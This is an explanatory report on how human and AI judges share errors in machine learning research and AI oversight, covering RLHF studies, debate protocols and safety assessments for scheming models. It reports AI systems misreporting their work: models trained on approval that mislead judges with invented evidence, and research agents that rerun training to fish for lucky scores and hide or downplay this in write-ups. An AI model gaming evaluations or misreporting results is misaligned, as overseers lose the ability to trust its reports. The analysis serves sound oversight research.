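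The old scores thus had a nearly constant bias. People were wrong to believe that a model would classify 83 percent of similar photographs correctly, but right to believe that it beat AlexNet. The study can't rule out a small amount of overfitting, which harder images may hide by widening the gaps between models. A test set made by the same procedure would also repeat any mistake in that procedure.

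Language-model benchmarks may be less reliable than ImageNet. ImageNet researchers learned from their models' scores on the test images, whereas a language model may have trained on the test questions and answers themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models reproduce complete questions and answers from 20 benchmarks. The models' ranking changes when they get no credit for those questions.

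### How the mistakes came to light

| Mistake | Time until exposed | What exposed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Often years; new cases still appear | Checks of code and data | Methods looked too good |
| Weakly tested defenses | Usually under two years | Stronger attacks | Defenses looked too good |
| Saliency maps | About four years for Guided Backpropagation | Random weights and labels | Maps looked more informative than they were |
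| Batch normalization | Three years | Deliberately added shift | A false reason for a real benefit |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Expert audit of problems a model failed; stricter tests | Errors in both directions |
| FrontierMath | About 18 months | AI-assisted review | Wrong reference answers penalized correct solutions |

Researchers found most of these mistakes by examining material that the original reviewers had not seen or by creating a situation with a known answer, such as a network with random weights. Rereading the papers would have exposed few of them. Mistakes that nobody can check for in one of these ways may still be undiscovered.

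The table also leaves out the accepted tests and explanations that held up, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a subfield is wrong. The reports on data leakage and the nine ICLR defenses come closest to giving a rate, but people examined both areas because they suspected a problem.

The direction of the errors is also uncertain evidence about reviewers. People who try to build on an exaggerated claim and fail can publish a paper about the failure. Few people use a method that reviewers wrongly dismissed, so its critics are less likely to find out that they were wrong. Known mistakes would therefore mostly favor published methods even if reviewers were equally likely to err in either direction.

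### Important work that reviewers doubted

Reviewers sometimes reject work that becomes important. ICLR's 2020 conference rejected RoBERTa, an improved way of training the language model BERT, and its 2024 conference rejected Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Both became widely used.

Stories of good papers being rejected are weak evidence of a shared error, because committees disagree so often that noise in individual judgments alone will produce many such rejections. Even repeated rejection can be bad luck. If 1,000 excellent papers each had a 30 percent chance of rejection at every conference, about 27 of them would be rejected three times in a row. People later remember those 27 and forget the papers that deserved rejection. A reviewer may also reject a paper for lack of novelty while believing everything in it.

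Experts are more likely to share doubts about a whole approach. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, about 5 percent of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 72 percent said the field focused too much on making models larger. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses.

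Large language models without built-in representations of linguistic structure are now used for most of the field's tasks, so these doubts look excessive. But the newer models depend on new training methods as well as size. "Too much focus" is also partly a judgment about priorities, and researchers may still find a problem that requires linguistic structure.

### What researchers think their peers believe

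People who say that a whole field believed something usually rely on their impression of their colleagues. Michael and colleagues tested such impressions by asking respondents to predict what share of active researchers would agree with each statement.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
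| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| Most published research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Models trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

Some of these gaps may reflect ignorance rather than a false belief. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. People with no idea what their peers think would choose the middle range or guess at random, so their predictions would average 50 percent. They would appear to overestimate support for every unpopular view and underestimate it for every popular one.

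Respondents expected the strong claim about scaling to be more popular than the claim that linguistic structure is necessary, but 17 percent agreed with the first and 50 percent with the second. Ignorance doesn't explain why they got the order wrong, because averaging in some uninformed guesses would bring the two predictions closer together but would not reverse them. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers thought.

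The sample could also be misleading because it contained too many people from the United States, and 37 percent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Industry researchers were less keen than academics on drawing from other disciplines, but 68 percent of them still supported it, well above the predicted 53 percent.

Mistaken impressions of this kind could make reviewers agree on a verdict that few of them privately support. A reviewer who distrusts benchmark scores may still accept a paper because of them, thinking that everyone else finds them sufficient. If several reviewers reason this way, their shared error comes from a false belief about one another. An organizer might reduce it by privately asking each reviewer whether they believe the claim. The survey did not examine reviewing, so how often this happens is unknown.

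Respondents' confidence did not indicate how accurate their predictions were. The 5 percent who were completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, more than any other group. Those who were only slightly confident were the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points. Giving more weight to confident judges, one of the remedies UK AISI wants to test, would have made these predictions slightly worse.

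## Judging AI output that was trained to be approved

Developers train many AI systems on people's approval, so a system can learn which mistakes its judges let through. In a 2024 experiment, such training led people to approve more wrong answers, although flaws in the setup probably exaggerated the effect. Those judges were not machine learning researchers. Researchers who closely examined AI-written machine learning research found serious problems, but their studies cover only a few projects.

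### How errors collect in blind spots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This procedure does not distinguish correct outputs from those that only look correct to the raters.

Suppose a system can write 100 different programs for a task, 50 right and 50 wrong, and judges approve 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. If all judges approve the same 60 programs, training on their approval makes those 60 more common until the system writes nothing else. Two-thirds of its programs are then right, up from half, but judges approve all of the wrong ones, up from 40 percent.

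If judges instead make mistakes independently, so that any right program has an 80 percent chance of approval and any wrong one has a 40 percent chance, every right program gets a higher average reward than every wrong one. Training can then remove the wrong programs altogether. A single judge makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the system can learn to exploit those mistakes only if judges share them.

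The example also shows that false approvals can become more common while the system improves, and without any intention to mislead.

### An early experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens to real judges. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

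For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbot answers on a website. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

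| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approvals (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the model's outputs more correct. Between 71 and 90 percent of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the results aren't due to a few gullible judges. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

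The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent, but the student's tests caught only the untrained model's mistake. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first. In the question-answering task, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

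As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled judges far less often.

### Saying yes too often or failing to see the difference

Judges who approve more wrong outputs may have become more lenient, or they may have become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of right outputs that a judge approves and F the share of wrong outputs that the judge approves. Then

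d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. The first measure, d′, is the judge's sensitivity. It is zero for someone who approves right and wrong outputs equally often. The second, c, is response bias, and a negative value means a lean toward "yes".

Suppose one judge approves 80 percent of right outputs and 40 percent of wrong ones, while another approves 60 and 20 percent. If half of the outputs are right, each judge is correct 70 percent of the time. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.1, but the first has a bias of −0.29, toward approval, and the second has a bias of +0.29, toward rejection. An organizer could correct the first judge's bias by requiring stronger evidence before approval. A bias is constant if every judge has it in the same direction and by the same amount.

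Low sensitivity is harder to correct. It can come from noise in the individual judge or from errors that judges share on particular items, and signal detection measures for a single judge can't separate the two.

The figures from Wen and colleagues point to lower sensitivity. Let R be the share of all outputs that are right and approved, W the share that are wrong and approved, and C the share that are right. The approval rate is then A = R + W, and the error rate is E = (C − R) + W. If C stays the same, ΔR = (ΔA − ΔE)/2 and ΔW = (ΔA + ΔE)/2. For programming, this gives no change in R and an increase of about 14 points in W. For question answering, R rose by 1 point with the general reward model and fell by about 5 with the specific one, while W rose by 8 and 11 points, respectively.

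Nearly all the additional approvals therefore went to wrong outputs. A judge who had only become more lenient would have approved more right ones too. The students' sensitivity fell by about 0.5. Their measured bias also moved toward "yes", although they probably had not lowered their standards. Bias is measured from the midpoint between right and wrong outputs, and that midpoint moved because the wrong programs looked better than before.

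Wen and colleagues also report correlations that help separate noise from shared error. Two students' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63, but their verdicts correlated with correctness at only 0.49. If the verdicts had only correctness in common, they would correlate at 0.49², or 0.24. The students evidently shared something else, probably a reliance on simple tests. Averaging the verdicts of an unlimited number of such students would raise the correlation with correctness to only 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62. These figures are rough because they come from ten students, but they suggest a large shared error of the kind that training can exploit.

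### A setup that left little to learn except persuasion

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reproduced the training result for question answering with the general reward model, but not the human study. They noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time, and looked for the reason in the original code.

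The code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The system therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, but a persuasive argument could still earn a reward.

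Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text was the main obstacle to learning.

Critics of the paper by Wen and colleagues conclude that the effect it reported is probably much too large, and for question answering this seems right. Wen and colleagues replied that real judges also lack the time to check long texts. That is true of some oversight, but their paper presented the setup as standard training without mentioning the shortened stories, so a reviewer who read only the paper could not have found the problem.

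However, the critique doesn't show that ordinary RLHF leaves judges unharmed. A system can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the example of the 100 programs. Chandna and colleagues would have had to show people the improved model's wrong answers to find out whether this happened.

The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, so the model could learn to solve the problems. The result's main weakness is that the reward came from a two-test rule rather than people's ratings, although that rule agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

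### Trusting a system that is usually right

Judges can also share an error because they all know that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate.

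Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting information as confirmation. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some sensitivity, but it didn't make them more accurate than GPT-4. They were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also received AI-written suggestions for what to research. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have had zero sensitivity and been right 75 percent of the time.

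A person and an AI can score higher together than either does alone, even if no one checks the AI's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 70 percent. If they stop guessing and defer to a model that is right on 75 percent of the questions they don't know, they will score 85 percent, but they will still miss every mistake the model makes on those questions.

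Recchia and colleagues think this strategy partly explains why, in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. On the test of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were right less often, perhaps because they talked longest about the hardest questions.

The participants knew little about the subjects, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that expert judges might show less of this bias. Machine learning researchers may know enough to challenge an AI system within their own subfield, but outside it their knowledge may be closer to that of these participants.

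### Hearing an argument for each side

In a debate, each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes to the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered two-choice questions about stories they could not read in full. They heard either a debate between two people who knew the story or a single "consultant", who argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancy. With AI debaters and consultants, they were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

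Judges recognized wrong answers more easily when an AI argued for them than when a person did, because the models of the time were poor at defending false answers. A system trained to win arguments could lose this weakness, so the result is weak evidence of how well judges would do against such a system.

Some of the errors depended on who was judging. The two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. If each had an 84 percent chance of being right in any debate, that would happen only about once in 500 times. Confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy, as judges of human debates who were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time.

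*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. Their accuracy in judging factual claims rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after AI debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy, in which an AI argues for one side. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points both overall and among judges with mainstream beliefs, so it helped the other judges about equally. Consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among mainstream judges but by only 1.4 points overall, so the other judges must have improved. The effect of a one-sided argument therefore depended on what people already believed.

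Both studies compared debate with a consultant who was often assigned the wrong answer, so judges gained almost nothing by trusting the consultant. An AI that chooses its own answer and is usually right is harder for debate to beat. In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who talked to a model were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than when they saw only a leading model's argument for the answer it had chosen.

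In an earlier project, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a problem that better judges might not solve. They tested debates with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules as they discovered ways to cheat. *Debate Update*, their account of the work, describes one way of cheating that they could not prevent. A dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find.

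Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater can't tell which. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 and will wrongly accept the whole argument, even if they never misjudge a step.

### Machine learning researchers judging AI research

None of the experiments above required judges to have research training in machine learning, but two studies from 2026 used judges who had it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.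 Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On the six-point scale, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting changed data from signals inside the model. When they failed, it concluded that no internal signal could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

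These reviewers had spent months on the questions and knew them much better than a typical conference reviewer would. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Both were coauthors of the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these possible biases and argue that the papers were poor enough for the verdicts to be clear.

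The study can't measure the reviewers' sensitivity, because someone who rejected every AI-written paper would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers that the agents consulted, and it applies to the human reviewers too. With only one expert score per paper, the study also can't show which of the experts' opinions others would share.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent the evidence, although seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. The agents abandoned their more attractive claims when experiments failed. The experts mostly had to recognize inadequate research, which may be easier than finding a hidden error in a convincing paper.

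The agents responded to criticism in a way that could make papers harder to judge. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it noticed many of the problems the experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, without redesigning the experiments. When a more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

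Epoch AI's study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), found more misleading reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method for language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for Sol's slower training, its method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

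Both models nevertheless reported inflated gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave even a useless method more chances at a lucky score, much like reporting the best of several random seeds. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored higher. It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol left them out of its own. Both models also overstated the originality of their methods.

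Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. The study also didn't compare models with different amounts of approval training, so it can't show that such training caused the exaggeration. A system rewarded for good results could also learn to exaggerate from an automatic score.

The researchers caught the inflated gains by checking the submissions and reading the models' transcripts. A reviewer who saw only Sol's write-up could not have known about the reruns. Knowledge of the literature also mattered, because a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorized, and its write-up did not mention the source.

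In both studies, experts with enough time and information found serious problems in AI-written research. But neither study had a complete list of the errors in the agents' work, so the share that the experts missed is unknown.

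## How judges' errors pass into an oversight procedure

An oversight procedure that combines many small human judgments can remove nearly all of their random error, but a much rarer error that judges share can still make the procedure fail, especially if an AI system learns where it occurs.

### One hundred leaf judgments

Suppose an AI-written paper concludes that a new model is safe, and this conclusion holds only if 100 smaller claims are all true. People judge each claim separately, which gives 100 leaf judgments.

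Suppose also that judges err only at random, and that each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. With one judge per claim, at least one of the 100 answers is almost certain to be wrong. If 15 judges answer each question independently and the majority decides, the majority is wrong only when at least eight of them are. The probability, summed over k from 8 to 15, is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(15−k) ≈ 0.000034

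or about 3 in 100,000. The chance that any of the 100 majorities is wrong is then about 0.3 percent, at a cost of 1,500 answers.

If the judges instead make no random errors but all give the same wrong answer to 1 percent of questions, asking 15 of them produces the same answer 15 times. If the 100 questions are independent draws, the chance that the judges get at least one wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. The procedure fails almost 200 times as often, even though these judges are right 99 percent of the time instead of 90.

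Questions within one argument are rarely independent. If they fall into ten groups of ten, and each group depends on a single belief, the chance of at least one wrong answer drops to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. But a wrong belief makes all ten answers in its group wrong, which could invalidate an argument that a single wrong answer would not.

In a debate, the effect of a judging error also depends on whether judges reject a true claim or accept a false one. If the conclusion is true but judges would wrongly reject one of the 100 claims, a dishonest opponent can win by steering the dispute to that claim. If the conclusion is false because one claim is false, an honest opponent will steer the dispute to that claim and win, unless judges wrongly accept it. The chance of that is only 1 percent for a claim picked at random, but the dishonest side writes the argument and can put the false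 claim where judges are likely to accept it.

AI judges tend to err by approving wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70 percent of the judges' errors were of this kind.

### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

UK AISI's post on dodging systematic errors, by its then chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, tries to design a debate that works even if judges share some mistakes. Let H(x) be the human answer to question x, and let μ be a probability distribution over questions. Irving assumes that

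Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

In the example of the 100 claims, ε is 0.01. Nobody knows which questions make up the wrong fraction. If people knew, they could handle those questions differently.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Irving also lets Bob choose a set of questions, containing at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate would put one of these questions to a human judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

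For example, suppose Alice claims that method A beats baseline B, but the researchers tuned only A. Judges in the field always believe that default settings are good enough for a baseline, so Alice wins under ordinary rules. Under Irving's rule, Bob can put questions about default settings in his set and overrule the judges. Alice then needs an argument that doesn't depend on their belief, such as a comparison in which both methods got the same amount of tuning.

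However, a dishonest Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The argument that needs all 100 claims would fail this test even if every claim were true, because Bob needs to overwrite only one answer.

Irving is less sure what happens with real debaters, whose computing power is limited. Bob's set may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a question belongs to the set, and Cliff returns to the same frozen state after each answer, so he can't adjust the set during the debate. The organizers can draw questions from μ to check that he doesn't place too many in the set. But Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance,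 which Irving concedes could be very hard.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters bring about

An error rate is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. Irving contrasts the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, the questions that reach judges once debaters have trained to win.

Suppose researchers test judges on 10,000 ordinary questions about machine learning papers and find 100 wrong answers, an error rate of 1 percent. All 100 are about whether default settings were good enough for a baseline. If trained debaters then steer half of all debates to the kind of question they got wrong, judges will be wrong in half of all debates, although their knowledge hasn't changed.

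Suppose judges err on a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and debaters ask no question more than K times as often as it appears under μ. The judges' error rate in debates is then at most Kε. If ε is 1 percent, this bound is 50 percent when K is 50, and it rules out nothing when K is 100. Training raises K by making the questions that judges get wrong more common, because a debater who finds such a question will ask it again.

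Something similar already happens with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model directly on an AI judge's approval leads it to exploit the judge, and that debate reduces the problem. But debate doesn't always prevent this exploitation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which debate training made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

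Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions the trained debaters bring to judges, and could then test judges on those questions instead of ordinary ones. But they would need to know the right answers, and further training would change the questions again. Irving therefore treats a low error rate as an assumption under either distribution.

### Whether anyone could measure ε

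In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check the judges against. Irving suggested that researchers compare ordinary judges with a larger team that has more expertise and time, if that team can give more accurate answers and the researchers know μ. Otherwise, he suggested that developers raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly.

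The comparison with a better team would reveal mistakes caused by haste or lack of knowledge, but not mistaken beliefs that the team shares with ordinary judges. If the team is right wherever the two disagree, the comparison therefore gives a minimum for ε. A second expert review of FrontierMath found perhaps one error in eight, which suggests that the true value could be much higher. To be 95 percent confident that judges are wrong on less than 1 percent of questions, researchers would also need a sample of about 300 questions on which the judges made no errors, with nearly perfect reference answers for all of them.

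Developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful, an option Irving says "isn't amazing". This shows how much judge error they can guard against while keeping debate useful, rather than how much error there is. If judges are wrong on 5 percent of questions and debate becomes useless once Bob can overwrite 2 percent, this method will give a value below 2 percent.

Dai also asked which kinds of claim have an argument that would survive Bob's interference, and offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the judge were an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, instead of a human, and the debate were about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs behave in ways that are relevant to that one, so Bob could overwrite the oracle's answers about all the relevant programs without exceeding ε. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the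 oracle.

Dai noted that this works only if Bob chooses his set after hearing the question. Irving didn't address the analogy in his reply, but in the version with Cliff, the organizers freeze Bob after they pose the question, so Dai's assumption seems to hold. If Bob had to choose before hearing the question, he couldn't aim his set at one argument. The set could still cover the judges' real mistakes, which don't depend on the debate's topic, but he would have to know their blind spots in every subject.

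### Arguments that survive a few wrong answers

Later theoretical work partly answers Dai's question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or unsupportive, so Bob has at least about a 26 percent chance of finding one by checking a single paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

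Li and colleagues let Bob win immediately if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Alice's overall claim is false, Bob can choose a sub-claim using a method that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is about 4 for a two-thirds majority and 100 for an argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true.

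The debate continues on the sub-claim that Bob picks, which Alice must then break down. After d steps, Bob has at least a ρ^(−d) chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge directly. With three steps and ρ = 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a false claim 99 percent of the time. Checking the whole tree would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

In the proof, however, human answers are correct by definition. If people are wrong on 1 percent of the questions that Bob reaches, an Alice who always gives the true answer has a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of 300 debates. To win them all, she has to predict the judges' mistakes and agree with them. Her overall conclusion can still be right, because a few wrong answers don't overturn a clear majority, but she is rewarded for repeating the judges' errors on individual questions.

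*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a similar condition to remove the need for a second debater. Its proofs let a single AI system convince a weaker verifier when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers were wrong.

Neither paper fully answers Dai's objection. Both concern how many wrong answers a particular argument can tolerate, but Irving's ε is a fraction of all the questions in μ. Ninety-nine questions about one research topic may be such a small part of μ that Bob could overwrite every answer, and the argument would then fail however large its majority was.

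Irving has also pointed out that people's shared errors could make even the full tree of questions give an unsafe answer, in which case a debate that perfectly matches the tree will give the same answer. One of Irving's examples is that people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes, at a time when many organizations plan to have AI systems do safety research under scalable oversight.

### Safety evidence that depends on one assumption

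Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, consider what could go wrong if developers used each generation of AI agents to study the next. This research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

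Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on models they have deliberately made deceptive. Somebody must then judge how much these results reveal about the next model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment of such questions is systematically flawed, so agents that learn from it will make mistakes that reviewers tend to accept.

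They also expect some AI mistakes to be unlike human ones. An agent might, for instance, give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. In most fields, later work corrects such errors, but here developers could release a dangerous model before anybody found the error.

A safety assessment can also go wrong even when every paper behind it reports its uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model being assessed passes all ten. If the tests are independent and the probability of scheming was 50 percent beforehand, it falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent.

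Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case every model passes. A scheming model would then pass all ten with probability

0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent. More tests of the same kind can't reduce it much further. Researchers who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90.

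Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods handle this poorly, because most combine the answers to small questions in a simple way, such as a chain of deductions. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Engineers sometimes map these dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, but people can only include the ones they know about.

### The evidence about human judges

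Bowkis and colleagues include flawed human judgment in their definition of the tasks they worry about. To show that alignment research contains such tasks, they therefore need evidence about human judges. The evidence they cite comes mostly from the history of other sciences.

The main example of a shared error is the luminiferous ether, the medium through which most 19th-century physicists thought light traveled. Polling more physicists would not have corrected this error. But this is a single example, chosen because the belief turned out to be false, so it can't show how often scientists share a mistake.

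They also cite a 2015 project that repeated psychology experiments, a paper by Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition, and one by Ioannidis on why science may fail to correct itself. None of these measures how machine learning researchers judge claims. The psychology project tested published results and, like reruns in machine learning, can't show what readers believed about them.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop reliable intuitions where events follow regular patterns and feedback lets them learn. Machine learning researchers often learn within hours whether a change to a program helped. They get no such feedback on whether an honesty test predicts the behavior of a much more capable model. Lack of feedback is a good reason to expect errors, but not necessarily shared ones. People without feedback may disagree, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that reasonable experts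 may disagree on tasks without clear evaluation criteria.

Closer evidence comes from machine learning itself. For example, reviewers accepted two rounds of image defenses that stronger attacks later defeated. The reviewers were the right kind of judge and shared an error, but critics chose to examine this area because they suspected a problem.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects people to evaluate much empirical alignment research fairly well, because he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

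Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally progressed, but they credit this to repeated attempts and corrections rather than good judgment at the first attempt. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much science would have progressed without the chance to correct mistakes. Nobody has measured this for alignment research. Carlsmith's comparison seems reasonable for experiments on current models, which allow many attempts. The comparison gives less support to judgments about whether the results will hold for a more capable model.

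Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the problem. In one, non-experts attempt tasks that are hard for them but easy for experts, and the experts' answers serve as ground truth. This method can't detect an error that the experts share. In the other, agents work on research problems that people have already solved but whose results the agents haven't seen. Human judges could work on such problems too, and the finished experiments would show whether they all expected the wrong result.

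### What each remedy removes

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better selection or training of judges, or better discussion among them, will be enough, because they consider human judgment fundamentally limited. Even so, each available remedy removes different errors.

| Remedy | Individual noise | Shared item error | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More judges of the same kind | Removes most of it | Leaves it unchanged | Little gain after the first few judges |
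| Judges with different training | Removes most of it | Removes errors that only some groups make | Different groups may hold the same false belief |
| Weighting by confidence | Removes some of it | Helps if mistaken judges are less sure | Confident judges can be wrong together |
| Targeted checklists | Reduces oversights | Removes errors that somebody has identified | Unknown errors remain, and false alarms may rise |
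| Rerunning experiments | Replaces the judgment | Replaces the judgment | Cost, and many questions have no experiment that settles them |

A panel of n judges whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ however many judges are added. (Here ρ is the correlation from the averaging formula, not the sensitivity of an argument.) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 and finds them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If judges shared errors on 5.1 percent of leaf questions, an argument that needed 100 correct answers would fail more than 99 percent of the time.

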